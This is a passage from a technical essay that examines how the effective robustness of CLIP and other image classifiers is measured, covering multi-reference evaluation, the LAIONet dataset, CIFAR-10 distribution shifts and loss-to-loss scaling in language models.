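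The LAION models and the mixtures pull the pooled line upward, which also explains why the ImageNet models average −9.45 points on ImageNet-R. The usual baseline, which *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) also uses, includes only models trained solely on the reference dataset. Against that baseline, the ImageNet models would average about zero, and the LAION models' gain on ImageNet-R would probably be closer to 19 points than to 9.5. The figure of 5.96 therefore understates the gain that earlier studies would have reported, and the average gap of 11.0 points between the two groups is again the better measure.

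### More than a mismatched reference set

The YFCC and LAION comparisons used similar models and the same four OOD test sets. On photographs, the LAION models' lead over ImageNet models is roughly the same as the YFCC models' lead, but on sketches and renditions it is several times larger. If LAION models looked robust only because ImageNet's validation set doesn't match their training data, the two leads should be similar on sketches and renditions too.

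| OOD test set | YFCC models' lead over ImageNet models, one reference | LAION models' lead, one reference | LAION models' lead, two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.92 | 2.63 | −0.08 |
| ObjectNet | 4.31 | 6.14 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet-R | 6.24 | 18.93 | −0.11 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.15 | 16.34 | −0.38 |

The comparison is rough, because the two halves of the study cover different classes and the models differ in accuracy. But a disadvantage on ImageNet photographs can't easily explain why the lead triples on renditions, quintuples on sketches and doesn't grow on ImageNet-V2. LAION models must have learned something about drawings and paintings that YFCC models mostly did not.

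The models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION fit this reading. With ImageNet as the only reference, their average effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch is more than four-fifths of the way from that of the ImageNet models to that of the LAION models, compared with about two-fifths on ObjectNet. A mixture that takes half of each dataset contains about twelve LAION images for every ImageNet image, so many of these models were trained on nearly as many of LAION's drawings as a pure LAION model.

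The plane nevertheless removes the whole lead, including the part specific to sketches and renditions. This may not show that LAION models lack robustness, because the plane could tilt to pass through both groups, or the LAION test set could itself measure skill at recognizing drawings. Shi and colleagues do not develop either objection, but both follow from the method's design.

### A plane can absorb a real difference

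Write X for a model's logit on ImageNet and Y for its logit on the LAION test set. The plane's prediction, w_x · X + w_y · Y + b, can be rearranged as

predicted logit = (w_x + w_y) · (X + Y)/2 + (w_y − w_x) · (Y − X)/2 + b.

The first term depends on the model's average performance on the two reference sets, and the second depends on the difference between its performance on each. That difference nearly identifies the training set, because ImageNet and LAION models each do relatively well on their own reference set. A least-squares fit can therefore use the second term to give each group its own offset, whatever the reason for the gap between the groups.

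Suppose that every ImageNet model scores 0.4 logits lower on LAION than on ImageNet, and every LAION model 0.4 logits higher. Suppose also that LAION models really are more robust, by 1.5 logits:

- for ImageNet models, logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.5 · X + 0.5 · Y − 1.5
- for LAION models, logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.5 · X + 0.5 · Y

An ImageNet model with logit accuracies of 1.10 and 0.70 on the two reference sets has an OOD accuracy of 35.4%. A LAION model with the same two logits in reverse order has an OOD accuracy of 71.1%. The plane with w_x = −1.375, w_y = 2.375 and b = −0.75 predicts the OOD accuracy of these and all other models in the two groups exactly. Under multi-reference evaluation, therefore, no model in either group has any effective robustness, even though the LAION model is twice as accurate as the ImageNet model on the shifted images and has the same average logit on the reference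 sets.

Shi and colleagues treat a high R² as a sign that models have similar effective robustness, and they suggest using the method only where the fit is good enough. The fit in this example is perfect, so a threshold on R² would not catch the problem. The weights would be more revealing. With a weight of −1.375 on ImageNet accuracy, if two models had equal LAION accuracy, the one that was better on ImageNet would be predicted to do worse on the shifted images. Such a large negative weight would be a warning that the plane was fitting a difference between groups of models. Shi and colleagues report how well their planes fit but not the weights.

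Fitting the plane to ImageNet models alone, as the single-reference convention fits its line, would not help. In the example, all ImageNet models satisfy Y = X − 0.4, so they lie along a single line, and infinitely many planes pass through that line. Real ImageNet models scatter a little around such a line, but the plane's tilt would then depend on that scatter. The fit therefore needs models from both sources, but including both lets it absorb a difference between them.

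### The mixed models and OpenCLIP

Two of the paper's checks are relevant to this objection. One fits the plane without the 56 mixed models, then measures how well the plane predicts them.

| OOD test set | Error for mixed models when included in the fit (points) | Error when left out (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.03 | 2.62 |
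| ObjectNet | 1.47 | 2.91 |

The error doubles on ObjectNet but rises by only about 30% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where it stays far below the single line's errors of 9.23 and 7.90 points over the whole collection. So the plane gives fairly good predictions for models trained on both ImageNet and LAION, which it could not do if it only labeled models as one or the other.

This still doesn't rule out a real difference between the groups. If a model gains real robustness to sketches as the share of LAION in its training data grows, its LAION accuracy also rises relative to its ImageNet accuracy, and the mixed models will end up close to the plane. Nguyen and colleagues found that the accuracy trend moves smoothly between sources as the proportions change, so we would expect this gradual movement whether or not the gain in robustness is real.

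The other check uses OpenCLIP models trained on all of LAION-400M, which has about 27 times as much data as LAION-15M. The fit did not include any of these models.

| OOD test set | OpenCLIP, one reference | OpenCLIP, two references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +4.70 | +0.38 |
| ImageNet-R | +39.80 | +7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +38.92 | −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | +6.94 | −1.35 |
| Average | +22.59 | +1.30 |

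The single-reference gains are far larger than those of the LAION-15M models, but the underlying advantage may not be, because the same advantage in logits adds fewer points when accuracy is very low. For example, an advantage of 1.9 logits adds 21 points to an accuracy of 5% but 44 points to an accuracy of 30%.

The plane's prediction for ImageNet-Sketch is impressive, reducing a gain of almost 39 points to a shortfall of 1.31. The OpenCLIP models were not used to fit the plane, and they use a different type of network, a vision transformer. The plane does less well on ImageNet-R, where a gain of 7.49 points remains, almost a fifth of the original. The average of 1.30 obscures this gain because two of the other three figures are negative. The LAION-15M models in the fit averaged −0.65 points on ImageNet-R, with a standard deviation of 1.05, so the OpenCLIP models are well outside their range.

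The type of network alone is unlikely to be the reason, since the plain CLIP models that Mu and colleagues trained on YFCC are also vision transformers, and they were below their plane on ImageNet-R. The reason might be the extra training data, or it might be an error in the plane. OpenCLIP is presumably much more accurate than any LAION model used to fit the plane, and a small error within the fitted range can grow to several points beyond it. The OpenCLIP results can't show which explanation is right, because they are so similar that they amount to a single observation (the standard deviation of their distances from the plane is at most 0.23 points on any test set).

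Even a perfect prediction for OpenCLIP would not answer the absorption objection. The OpenCLIP models come from the same source as the LAION models in the fit, so they should also do relatively well on the LAION test set. If the plane has absorbed a real advantage of LAION models, it will predict OpenCLIP's accuracy correctly too. The check guards against overfitting to particular models, but absorption concerns what all LAION models have in common. Testing for it would require models that could do well on the LAION test set without doing well on sketches, such as models trained on LAION's photographs without its drawings. These models would keep most of their advantage on the LAION test set, so the plane would predict high accuracy on sketches even if they didn't achieve it.

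### Drawings in the reference set

The LAION test set raises a separate problem, which would remain even if the plane's weights were reliable. Controlling for accuracy on a reference set makes sense when that set measures general skill at classifying familiar images. If the set also contains sketches and paintings, controlling for accuracy on it removes part of the skill being studied, which statisticians call over-control.

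*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) estimates that renditions make up between 7.90% and 13.86% of a deduplicated LAION-400M, compared with 0.40% to 1.18% of ImageNet's training set. If the LAION test set has the same share of them as LAION-400M, about 1,600 to 2,800 of its 20,400 images are renditions. The true number could be higher or lower, because searching captions for class names may favor one kind of image.

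OpenAI's CLIP scored 60% on ImageNet-Sketch and the ResNet-101 scored 25%. If a LAION model and an ImageNet model differ by the same 35 points on the renditions in the LAION test set, those images alone put the LAION model ahead by roughly 2.8 to 4.9 points on the whole set. That lead would be a substantial part of a home advantage like the 0.4 logits in the example above, which equals about 10 points near 50% accuracy. It is much smaller than the 16-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch, but the regression can multiply it. The two problems can therefore reinforce each other, because drawings in the reference set widen the difference that separates the groups in the plane.

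The method assumes that the reference sets resemble each other more than they resemble the OOD images. This is doubtful for LAION, even though Shi and colleagues say that the images in all three training collections normally come from social media. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R resemble LAION-400M more closely than they resemble ImageNet's training images. Among their limitations, Shi and colleagues ask whether these test sets are still out-of-distribution for models trained on large web collections, and say that they have not studied how differences between the reference sets affect the results.

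Neither of their checks helps here, because the mixed models and the OpenCLIP models are all evaluated on the same LAION test set, which includes drawings. A better check would be to remove the renditions from that test set, by hand if necessary, and fit the plane again. If the LAION models' effective robustness stayed near zero, the drawings in the test set could not be the reason, although the plane might still be absorbing a difference between the groups.

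One could argue that this isn't over-control, because if LAION models trained on thousands of sketches, a reference set that matches their training data ought to include some. On this view, the plane correctly shows that LAION models do about as well on sketches as their performance on their own kind of data predicts. This is a fair defense of the number, but the number then doesn't show whether LAION models can handle kinds of images they haven't seen, because neither the reference set nor the OOD set includes any. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. For LAION models on sketches and renditions, this conclusion is sound if it is about how predictable their scores are, but the evidence doesn't support it as a claim about how well they generalize.

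### Effective robustness since 2023

Later studies have mostly kept to a single reference set. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compares CLIP with the 78 standard models that Taori and colleagues used, and predicts accuracy under distribution shift from one standard test set. Its effective robustness figures therefore still don't show whether CLIP's accuracy is unusually high under shift or unusually low on the standard test set.

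*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) measures effective robustness separately for ten visual factors, such as the object's shape or pattern, and finds that CLIP models are generally more robust than other ImageNet models on six of them. A low score on the reference set should raise a model's apparent robustness on every factor, so a lead on only six is some evidence that mismatch isn't the full explanation. The study also finds that CLIP's strengths vary with its training data, which is consistent with the difference between YFCC and LAION models on sketches.

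*LCA-on-the-Line* is the most direct response to multi-reference evaluation. It measures how severe a model's mistakes on ImageNet are. Shi, Gare and colleagues object to the extra evaluation runs, but these seem a minor burden, as testing a model on another 20,400 images is quick. The larger burden is training 107 models to fit the plane, which their method also avoids. They accept that ImageNet may not be in-distribution for CLIP and use it only as a common point of comparison.

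Their approach has an advantage on drawings, where the LAION test set is weakest. ImageNet contains hardly any drawings, so being good at them can't improve a model's severity score, yet severity still predicts accuracy on drawings well. Predicting from severity instead of ImageNet accuracy reduced the average error across 75 models by about 60% on both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R and by almost three-quarters on ObjectNet, but made it four times as large on ImageNet-V2. The result doesn't depend entirely on WordNet's tree of classes. The team also built 75 alternative trees by grouping classes whose images a trained network represents similarly. With these trees, the correlation between severity and OOD accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch averaged 0.77, compared with 0.90 with WordNet. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and OOD accuracy was 0.28.

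However, the absorption problem applies to severity too. CLIP models make milder mistakes on ImageNet than ordinary classifiers do, so severity also helps distinguish the two families, and any variable that distinguishes them will raise R² in a pooled fit. Comparing four of the models gives an idea of how much this matters (lower severity means milder mistakes).

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Severity of mistakes | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
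|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 6.643 | 20.2 | 33.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 6.539 | 23.5 | 36.1 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 6.327 | 33.2 | 56.2 |
| CLIP, larger ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 6.166 | 41.5 | 68.1 |

If the severity of a model's mistakes reflects a general skill, a given improvement in severity should bring the same gain in accuracy within a family of models as between families. This holds on ImageNet-Sketch, where a drop of 0.1 in severity comes with a gain of 3.2 points between the two ordinary classifiers, 5.2 between the two CLIP models and 4.6 between the families. On ImageNet-R the corresponding gains are 3.0, 7.4 and 9.5 points, so CLIP's lead on renditions is larger than the severity of its mistakes would suggest. Four models are too few to establish this, but the same comparison across all 75 would show how much of the single trend comes from the gap between the families.

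## ImageNet rebuilt from LAION captions

A second reference set can correct for the match between ImageNet and its own classifiers, but it doesn't explain the match. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2025) points to the way ImageNet's makers chose their images as a likely cause. They collected candidates from image search engines and paid annotators to look at each one and accept or reject it. Shirali and Hardt repeated the search on LAION-400M but replaced the annotators with rules that use only the captions. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has most of ImageNet's classes but much more varied images.

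### How they built LAIONet

WordNet gives every ImageNet class one or more names and a short definition. Shirali and Hardt first looked for captions that contain one of these names and found them in about 21 million of the 400 million pairs. Many of those captions use the name in another sense. "Puma", for example, is one of WordNet's names for the cougar, but on the web it usually means the brand.

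To filter these out, they used CLIP's text encoder to compare each caption with the name and definition of its class. The encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the texts have nearly the same meaning. They required a similarity of at least 0.82, because a higher threshold would have removed many classes. They also dropped images that fitted more than one class, that LAION marks as unsafe, or that had the class name written in them.

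This left 822,000 images in 915 classes. The classes are very uneven in size, and a tenth of them have fewer than 13 images.

### ImageNet models lose accuracy on it and CLIP hardly does

Shirali and Hardt tested four families of classifiers trained on ImageNet. With every class counted equally, these models were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's validation set, and most of the best models lost at least 10 points. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed by only about 2 points between the two datasets.

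Weighting each class by its frequency in LAIONet lowered the classifiers' accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. The same weights also lower accuracy on ImageNet, so this second drop has little to do with LAIONet's images. The models are somewhat worse at common classes, perhaps because common objects come in more varieties.

The first drop seems to come from the images. For each class, Shirali and Hardt measured how similar the pictures were to each other, again using cosine similarity but with CLIP's image encoder. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, and three other image encoders gave the same result or a stronger one. The classifiers also did worst in the classes where LAIONet was more varied.

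ImageNet models have trouble with some LAIONet images, such as those of pillows that aren't rectangular, boletes (a kind of mushroom) in a frying pan, and statues and paintings of Egyptian cats. In a few classes, the failures come from the label. ImageNet's "brass" class, for instance, means a memorial made of brass, while LAIONet's images show brass in a broader sense.

### Choosing by caption and choosing by eye

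Shirali and Hardt propose a causal explanation, in which a class gives rise to both images and their accompanying text. If a dataset's makers select on the text alone, their choice can depend on the image only through the information about it in the text, and a short caption contains little beyond the class. The selected images should therefore be close to a random sample of that class. Annotators who see the image can also respond to its angle, background and style, and they are more likely to agree on a picture that shows the object in its usual form.

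A hypothetical example shows how this affects accuracy. Suppose 60% of the web's pictures of a class are typical and 40% are unusual, and captions name the class equally often for both. A caption search then returns the same 60:40 mix. If annotators accept 90% of the typical pictures but only 30% of the unusual ones, 82% of the pictures they accept are typical. Two models, one trained on each kind of dataset, might score as follows.

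| | Typical pictures (%) | Unusual pictures (%) | Caption-selected test set (%) | Annotator-selected test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on annotators' choices | 90 | 60 | 78.0 | 84.5 |
| Model trained on captioned images | 80 | 75 | 78.0 | 79.1 |

Both models classify 78% of the web's pictures of this class correctly, but the first scores more than 5 points higher on the annotators' test set.

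### Evidence for the explanation

The best evidence comes from ImageNet-V2, because Recht and colleagues made three versions of it from one pool of Flickr images. The versions differ in selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that an image shows its class. Selection frequency averages 0.93 in the strictest version, 0.85 in the middle one and 0.73 in the loosest, which most later studies call ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues reported that ImageNet models score about 2 points higher on the strictest version than on ImageNet, and about 12 points lower on the loosest. Shirali and Hardt found that the loosest version is about as varied as LAIONet, and that most models lose about as much accuracy on it as on LAIONet. The stricter versions are less varied and more like ImageNet.

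The loosest version should resemble ImageNet the most, because Recht and colleagues deliberately matched it to ImageNet's selection frequency, which they measured at 0.71. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains much of why it doesn't. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten annotators. If seven out of ten accept an image, its true frequency is probably lower than 0.7 if it came from an unfiltered Flickr pool, where most images are poor, and higher if it came from ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered for good ones.

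Engstrom and colleagues showed every image to 40 new annotators, who accepted ImageNet's images 85.2% of the time and those of the loosest version 80.7% of the time. ImageNet's selection was therefore stricter than the matching suggested. After correcting for this, they could explain all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy. A small difference in how readily annotators accept an image can evidently change the accuracy of ImageNet models by several points. Variety may not be the whole reason, because images with a low selection frequency are also more likely to be confusing or mislabeled.

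Two other checks use the original Flickr text that Fang and colleagues recovered for about a third of ImageNet's training images. If ImageNet's makers had in effect selected images by their text, this text should usually match the image's class. Most of it does, but a sizable minority matches poorly, and in those cases, on average, at least 5% of the other classes fit the text better. These images must have been selected for something other than their text, unless the search engines used text that is now lost, a possibility Shirali and Hardt acknowledge.

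They then retrieved the LAION image whose caption was most similar to each recovered text. In almost 70% of the classes, the retrieved images were more varied than ImageNet's. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison changes the source of the images as well as the selection method, and drawings, product shots and advertisements are more common on the web as a whole than on a photo-sharing site. The captions also match the recovered texts only roughly, and the difference in variety shrinks as the match gets closer.

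In a further experiment, Shirali and Hardt kept the source the same by building four datasets of about equal size from LAION. Successive datasets relied less on the similarity between caption and class and more on the similarity between image and class, as measured by CLIP. They became steadily less varied, and the last was less varied than ImageNet. Selection by CLIP may differ from selection by an annotator, but the experiment shows that selecting by the image can make a dataset less varied even when the source is the same.

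### CLIP helped to choose the images

CLIP was used twice in building LAIONet. LAION includes only image-caption pairs with a high enough CLIP similarity score, and Shirali and Hardt then used CLIP's text encoder to compare captions with ImageNet class definitions. They warn that this may give CLIP an advantage.

To test the second stage, "What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION" rebuilt LAIONet with MPNet, a text encoder unrelated to CLIP. It also made versions with only the 50 best-matching images of each class.

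| Version of LAIONet | Images | Classes | Accuracy lost by ImageNet models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with CLIP's text encoder | 822,000 | 915 | 5 to 12 |
| Selected with MPNet | 831,000 | 938 | 10 to 15 |
| CLIP's text encoder, best 50 per class | 39,000 | 915 | 7 to 10 (models with high ImageNet accuracy) |
| MPNet, best 50 per class | 41,000 | 938 | 7 to 10 (models with high ImageNet accuracy) |

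ImageNet models lose at least as much accuracy when MPNet replaces CLIP's text encoder, so that encoder isn't the reason they do badly. But every LAION image had already passed CLIP's filter, which takes the image into account, so LAIONet isn't selected purely by text with either encoder. Judging by the experiment with four datasets, the filter probably made LAIONet less varied and reduced its contrast with ImageNet.

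CLIP's own result is harder to trust because CLIP was used to filter the images. Removing pairs that CLIP scores as poor matches will tend to remove images that it would misclassify. This may partly explain why CLIP's accuracy differs by only 2 points on LAIONet. ImageNet models lose about as much on LAIONet as on ImageNet-V2, but OpenAI's best CLIP model lost 6 points on ImageNet-V2. The 2-point and 6-point figures may not come from the same CLIP model.

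Selecting images by text also skews the dataset. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made variants of LAIONet with different similarity thresholds and confirmed that a higher threshold gives a narrower range of images. A lower threshold presumably lets in more wrong labels, which also make a class look varied and reduce accuracy.

For *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), a team at Harvard rebuilt LAIONet from a newer release of LAION because many of the original links no longer work. Twelve reviewers removed mislabeled and ambiguous images in two rounds, leaving 25,252 images in 757 classes. The team used this set to evaluate image generators, but testing ImageNet classifiers and CLIP on it would help show how much of the drop on LAIONet comes from bad labels. The test would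 not isolate the effect of bad labels, though, because the reviewers also removed ambiguous images, as ImageNet's annotators did.

### What this implies for effective robustness

Shirali and Hardt do not compute effective robustness, so the consequences for it have to be inferred. If annotators favored typical pictures in both the training and validation sets, a classifier trained on ImageNet can specialize in those pictures. Its validation accuracy would then overstate how well it recognizes the same objects elsewhere, and part of CLIP's distance from the accuracy trend would come from using ImageNet as the in-distribution test set.

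By a rough calculation, that part could be about a fifth of CLIP's lead. The ResNet-101 and OpenAI's best CLIP model both score 76.2% on ImageNet. If the ResNet-101 loses 10 points on LAIONet and CLIP loses 2, the losses are 0.49 and 0.11 on the logit scale, so ImageNet's selection would raise the ResNet-101's score by about 0.38 logits relative to CLIP's. With an accuracy trend of slope 1, correcting for this would raise the accuracy the trend predicts for CLIP by 8 to 9 points on ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, where CLIP actually leads by 35, 40 and 51 points. A steeper slope would make the correction larger, but the estimate is otherwise generous, because it uses a loss near the top of the range for ImageNet models and accepts CLIP's small loss without adjustment.

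CLIP's training data presumably included plenty of unusual pillows, so its success with them is no sign that it can handle kinds of images it has never seen. One could still argue that a model which copes with unusual pillows is more robust, and that there is nothing to correct. This is close to the view of Nguyen and colleagues, who treat robustness as consistency between test sets, and it is reasonable if the aim is to choose a model for varied photographs. LAIONet also contains paintings and other graphics, so using it as a reference set would raise the same problem as using the LAION test set of Shi and colleagues.

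ImageNet is still useful for comparing ImageNet models with each other. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) used captions to build a dataset the size of ImageNet's training set with 1,000 entirely different classes, and trained nine well-known types of network on it from scratch. The best reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but the nine ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, conclude from results like these that ImageNet scores are good evidence of how models rank but poor evidence of how accurate they will be on other image-classification tasks. A ranking isn't enough to measure effective robustness, which depends on a model's exact ImageNet accuracy. The networks in *ImageNot* were also all trained on the same data, whereas CLIP and ImageNet classifiers are trained on different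 data.

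## The same question for CIFAR-10 classifiers and language models

In the YFCC and LAION comparisons, the models that looked more robust had learned from captions. If the mismatched reference set caused this apparent gain, a similar gain should appear when both groups of models learn from class labels. It might also appear in models that process text instead of images. Researchers have studied both cases, but they used a multi-reference evaluation only in the first.

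### ImageNet classifiers above the CIFAR-10 line

CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web thumbnails. Researchers later drew two new test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, from the same collection, much as Recht and colleagues returned to Flickr for ImageNet-V2. A third test set with the same ten classes, CINIC-10, consists mostly of shrunken ImageNet images.

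*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested about a thousand CIFAR-10 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to modern networks. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted accuracy on each of the three shifted test sets with an R² above 0.99. Using less training data, stopping early or changing the training settings moved models along the same linear trend but not off it.

ImageNet classifiers that had never trained on CIFAR-10 did deviate from the line. Testing them required mapping ImageNet classes to CIFAR-10 classes, because ImageNet has more than 100 classes of dog, for example, while CIFAR-10 has one. Miller and colleagues did this by hand, roughly following WordNet, and ignored the ImageNet classes with no counterpart. Of the remaining classes, they took the one the model scored highest and counted its CIFAR-10 class as the answer, so a model that mistook a beagle for a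 foxhound was still correct.

On CIFAR-10.2, these classifiers were above the line that CIFAR-10 models follow, so models don't need to train on captions to get above it. Two CLIP models were also above the line, but by less. ImageNet models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were back on the line.

Miller and colleagues attributed this partly to the advantage CIFAR-10 models have on their own test set, as Shi and colleagues did later. But the ImageNet models also lost some accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, so Miller and colleagues concluded that its images are somewhat harder too.

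### Most of the gain disappears here too

Shi and colleagues compared 148 ordinary classifiers: 21 trained on CIFAR-10, 89 on ImageNet and 38 on mixtures of the two. They used the same mapping approach and also applied it to ImageNet's test set, so every model had an accuracy on both reference sets.

| OOD test set | CIFAR-10 models, one reference | ImageNet models, one reference | Gap | CIFAR-10 models, two references | ImageNet models, two references | Gap |
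|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | −1.68 | +1.05 | 2.73 | −1.43 | +0.10 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | −1.65 | +3.91 | 5.56 | −0.76 | +0.56 | 1.32 |
| CINIC-10 | −0.96 | +2.77 | 3.73 | −0.08 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Average | −1.43 | +2.58 | 4.01 | −0.76 | +0.04 | 0.80 |

With CIFAR-10 as the only reference set, the ImageNet models have an average effective robustness of 2.58 points, consistent with Miller and colleagues' finding. With both reference sets, the average is 0.04 points. This slightly overstates the drop, because ImageNet models make up 60% of the collection and a least-squares plane stays close to the largest group. The gap between the groups is again the fairer measure, and it shrinks by four-fifths, about as much as in the YFCC comparison.

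On CIFAR-10.2, changing the in-distribution test set reverses the result, as it did on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet models score higher than CIFAR-10 models with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, but lower than CIFAR-10 models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The lower score is not surprising, because CIFAR-10.2 consists of the same kind of small images that CIFAR-10 models trained on.

The correction works least well on CIFAR-10.1, where the CIFAR-10 models are still 1.43 points below the plane and more than half of the original gap remains. This could be a real weakness of models trained on a small set of low-resolution images, or an accident of the test set. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so a deficit of 1.43 points amounts to fewer than 30 of them, and all the models are tested on the same images.

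These results are good evidence that a mismatched reference set can produce an apparent gain without captions. They are weaker evidence about robustness to unfamiliar images, because each of the three test sets is close to one group's training data. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 come from the same source as CIFAR-10, and CINIC-10 comes largely from ImageNet. As a result, the reference sets don't meet the method's requirement that they be closer to each other than to the shifted images.

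### Why models with the same training data share a line

Miller and colleagues also propose a simple mathematical model of the trend. Each image is a point in d dimensions and belongs to one of two classes, y = 1 or y = −1. The points in each class scatter around the center y · μ with a standard deviation of σ in every direction. Distribution shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ to γσ.

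A linear classifier with weights θ labels a point x by the sign of θ · x. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The classifier's accuracy on the original data is Φ(a), where a = θ · μ / (‖θ‖σ), and its accuracy on the shifted data is

Φ( (α/γ) · a + (β/(γσ)) · (θ · Δ)/‖θ‖ ).

The second term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. The original data contain no information about Δ, and in high dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this term is close to zero for a classifier trained only on those data. Accuracy on the shifted data then depends only on accuracy on the original data. If both accuracies are plotted on the probit scale (the inverse of Φ, similar to the logit scale), all such classifiers fall on one line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, any such classifier that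 scores 90% on the original data should score about 81.5% on the shifted data, whatever the training method.

Data from another source can contain information about Δ, in which case the second term no longer vanishes. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution, displaced partly in the same direction as the shifted data. Accuracy rose on the shifted data and fell on the original data, and each amount of extra data gave roughly its own line. Both changes moved the models above the trend, and the height of the new line doesn't show how much each contributed.

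Results on real datasets are less consistent. On a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new one, so there was no trend against which to measure effective robustness. Models pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line as models trained only on the task for satellite images, but on a different line for photographs from wildlife cameras. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's weights small, also shifted the pretrained models' line on the wildlife photographs. Factors other than training data can therefore move a line, even for image classifiers.

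### Ranking models that share a training set

If the plane corrects a flaw in the line, one might also expect it to be better at ranking models with the same training data. Shi and colleagues compared the plane's ranking with the line's using Kendall's τ, as they did for the YFCC and LAION models. For the line, they used each group's own reference set, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

| Models ranked | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CINIC-10 |
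|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CIFAR-10 models | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 89 ImageNet models | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The rankings of the CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1 agree on 206 of the 210 pairs. For the ImageNet models on the same test set, they agree on only about 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. The lowest value in the study is −0.49, for LAION models on ImageNet-V2.

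Because the rankings can disagree this much, Shi and colleagues offer the plane only as a supplement when all the models share a training set. A more basic reason to keep the line in that case is that CIFAR-10 is itself a shifted test set for a model trained only on ImageNet. If one ImageNet model is more accurate than another on data from every unfamiliar source, its CIFAR-10 accuracy is higher too, so the accuracy predicted by the plane already includes part of its robustness.

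The plane's ranking also depends on which other models are in the comparison. For ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, τ is 0.51 when YFCC supplies the second reference set and 0.31 when LAION does. Some of that difference may come from the different classes in the two comparisons, but a ranking of ImageNet models shouldn't depend on whether the comparison also includes LAION models.

### Loss-to-loss scaling in language models

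A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. A model's loss on one kind of text predicts its loss on another, and researchers call this relationship loss-to-loss scaling.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models of one architecture on six datasets. They found that a model's losses on two datasets, L_x and L_y, follow a shifted power law:

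L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the same data could reach with unlimited size and unlimited data, and K and κ come from the fit. Subtracting E_y and taking logarithms gives

ln(L_y − E_y) ≈ ln K + κ · ln(L_x − E_x),

which is a straight line. The logarithm thus does for losses what the logit does for accuracies.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what determines this curve, following the approach of the work on image classifiers. They changed one part of the training setup, trained new models from scratch, and checked whether the results fell on the old curve. They also included published models with up to 20 billion parameters, for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of a model during or after training). They measured test loss on the correct answers to nine question-answering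 and reasoning tasks.

To compare two curves, they calculated the area between them over a loss range of 2 bits per byte. Bits per byte is a unit that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

| What they changed | Variants in their own training runs | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile (three large text collections) | 0.22 |
| Architecture | Llama (a transformer), Mamba (a state-space model) | 0.02 |
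| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | 0.01 |
| Model size | About 60 to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | Learning rate, schedule, weight decay | 0.02 |

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve by 0.11 bits per byte on average, about ten times as much as any other change. The small effect of architecture is the most striking result, since Llama and Mamba process text in very different ways.

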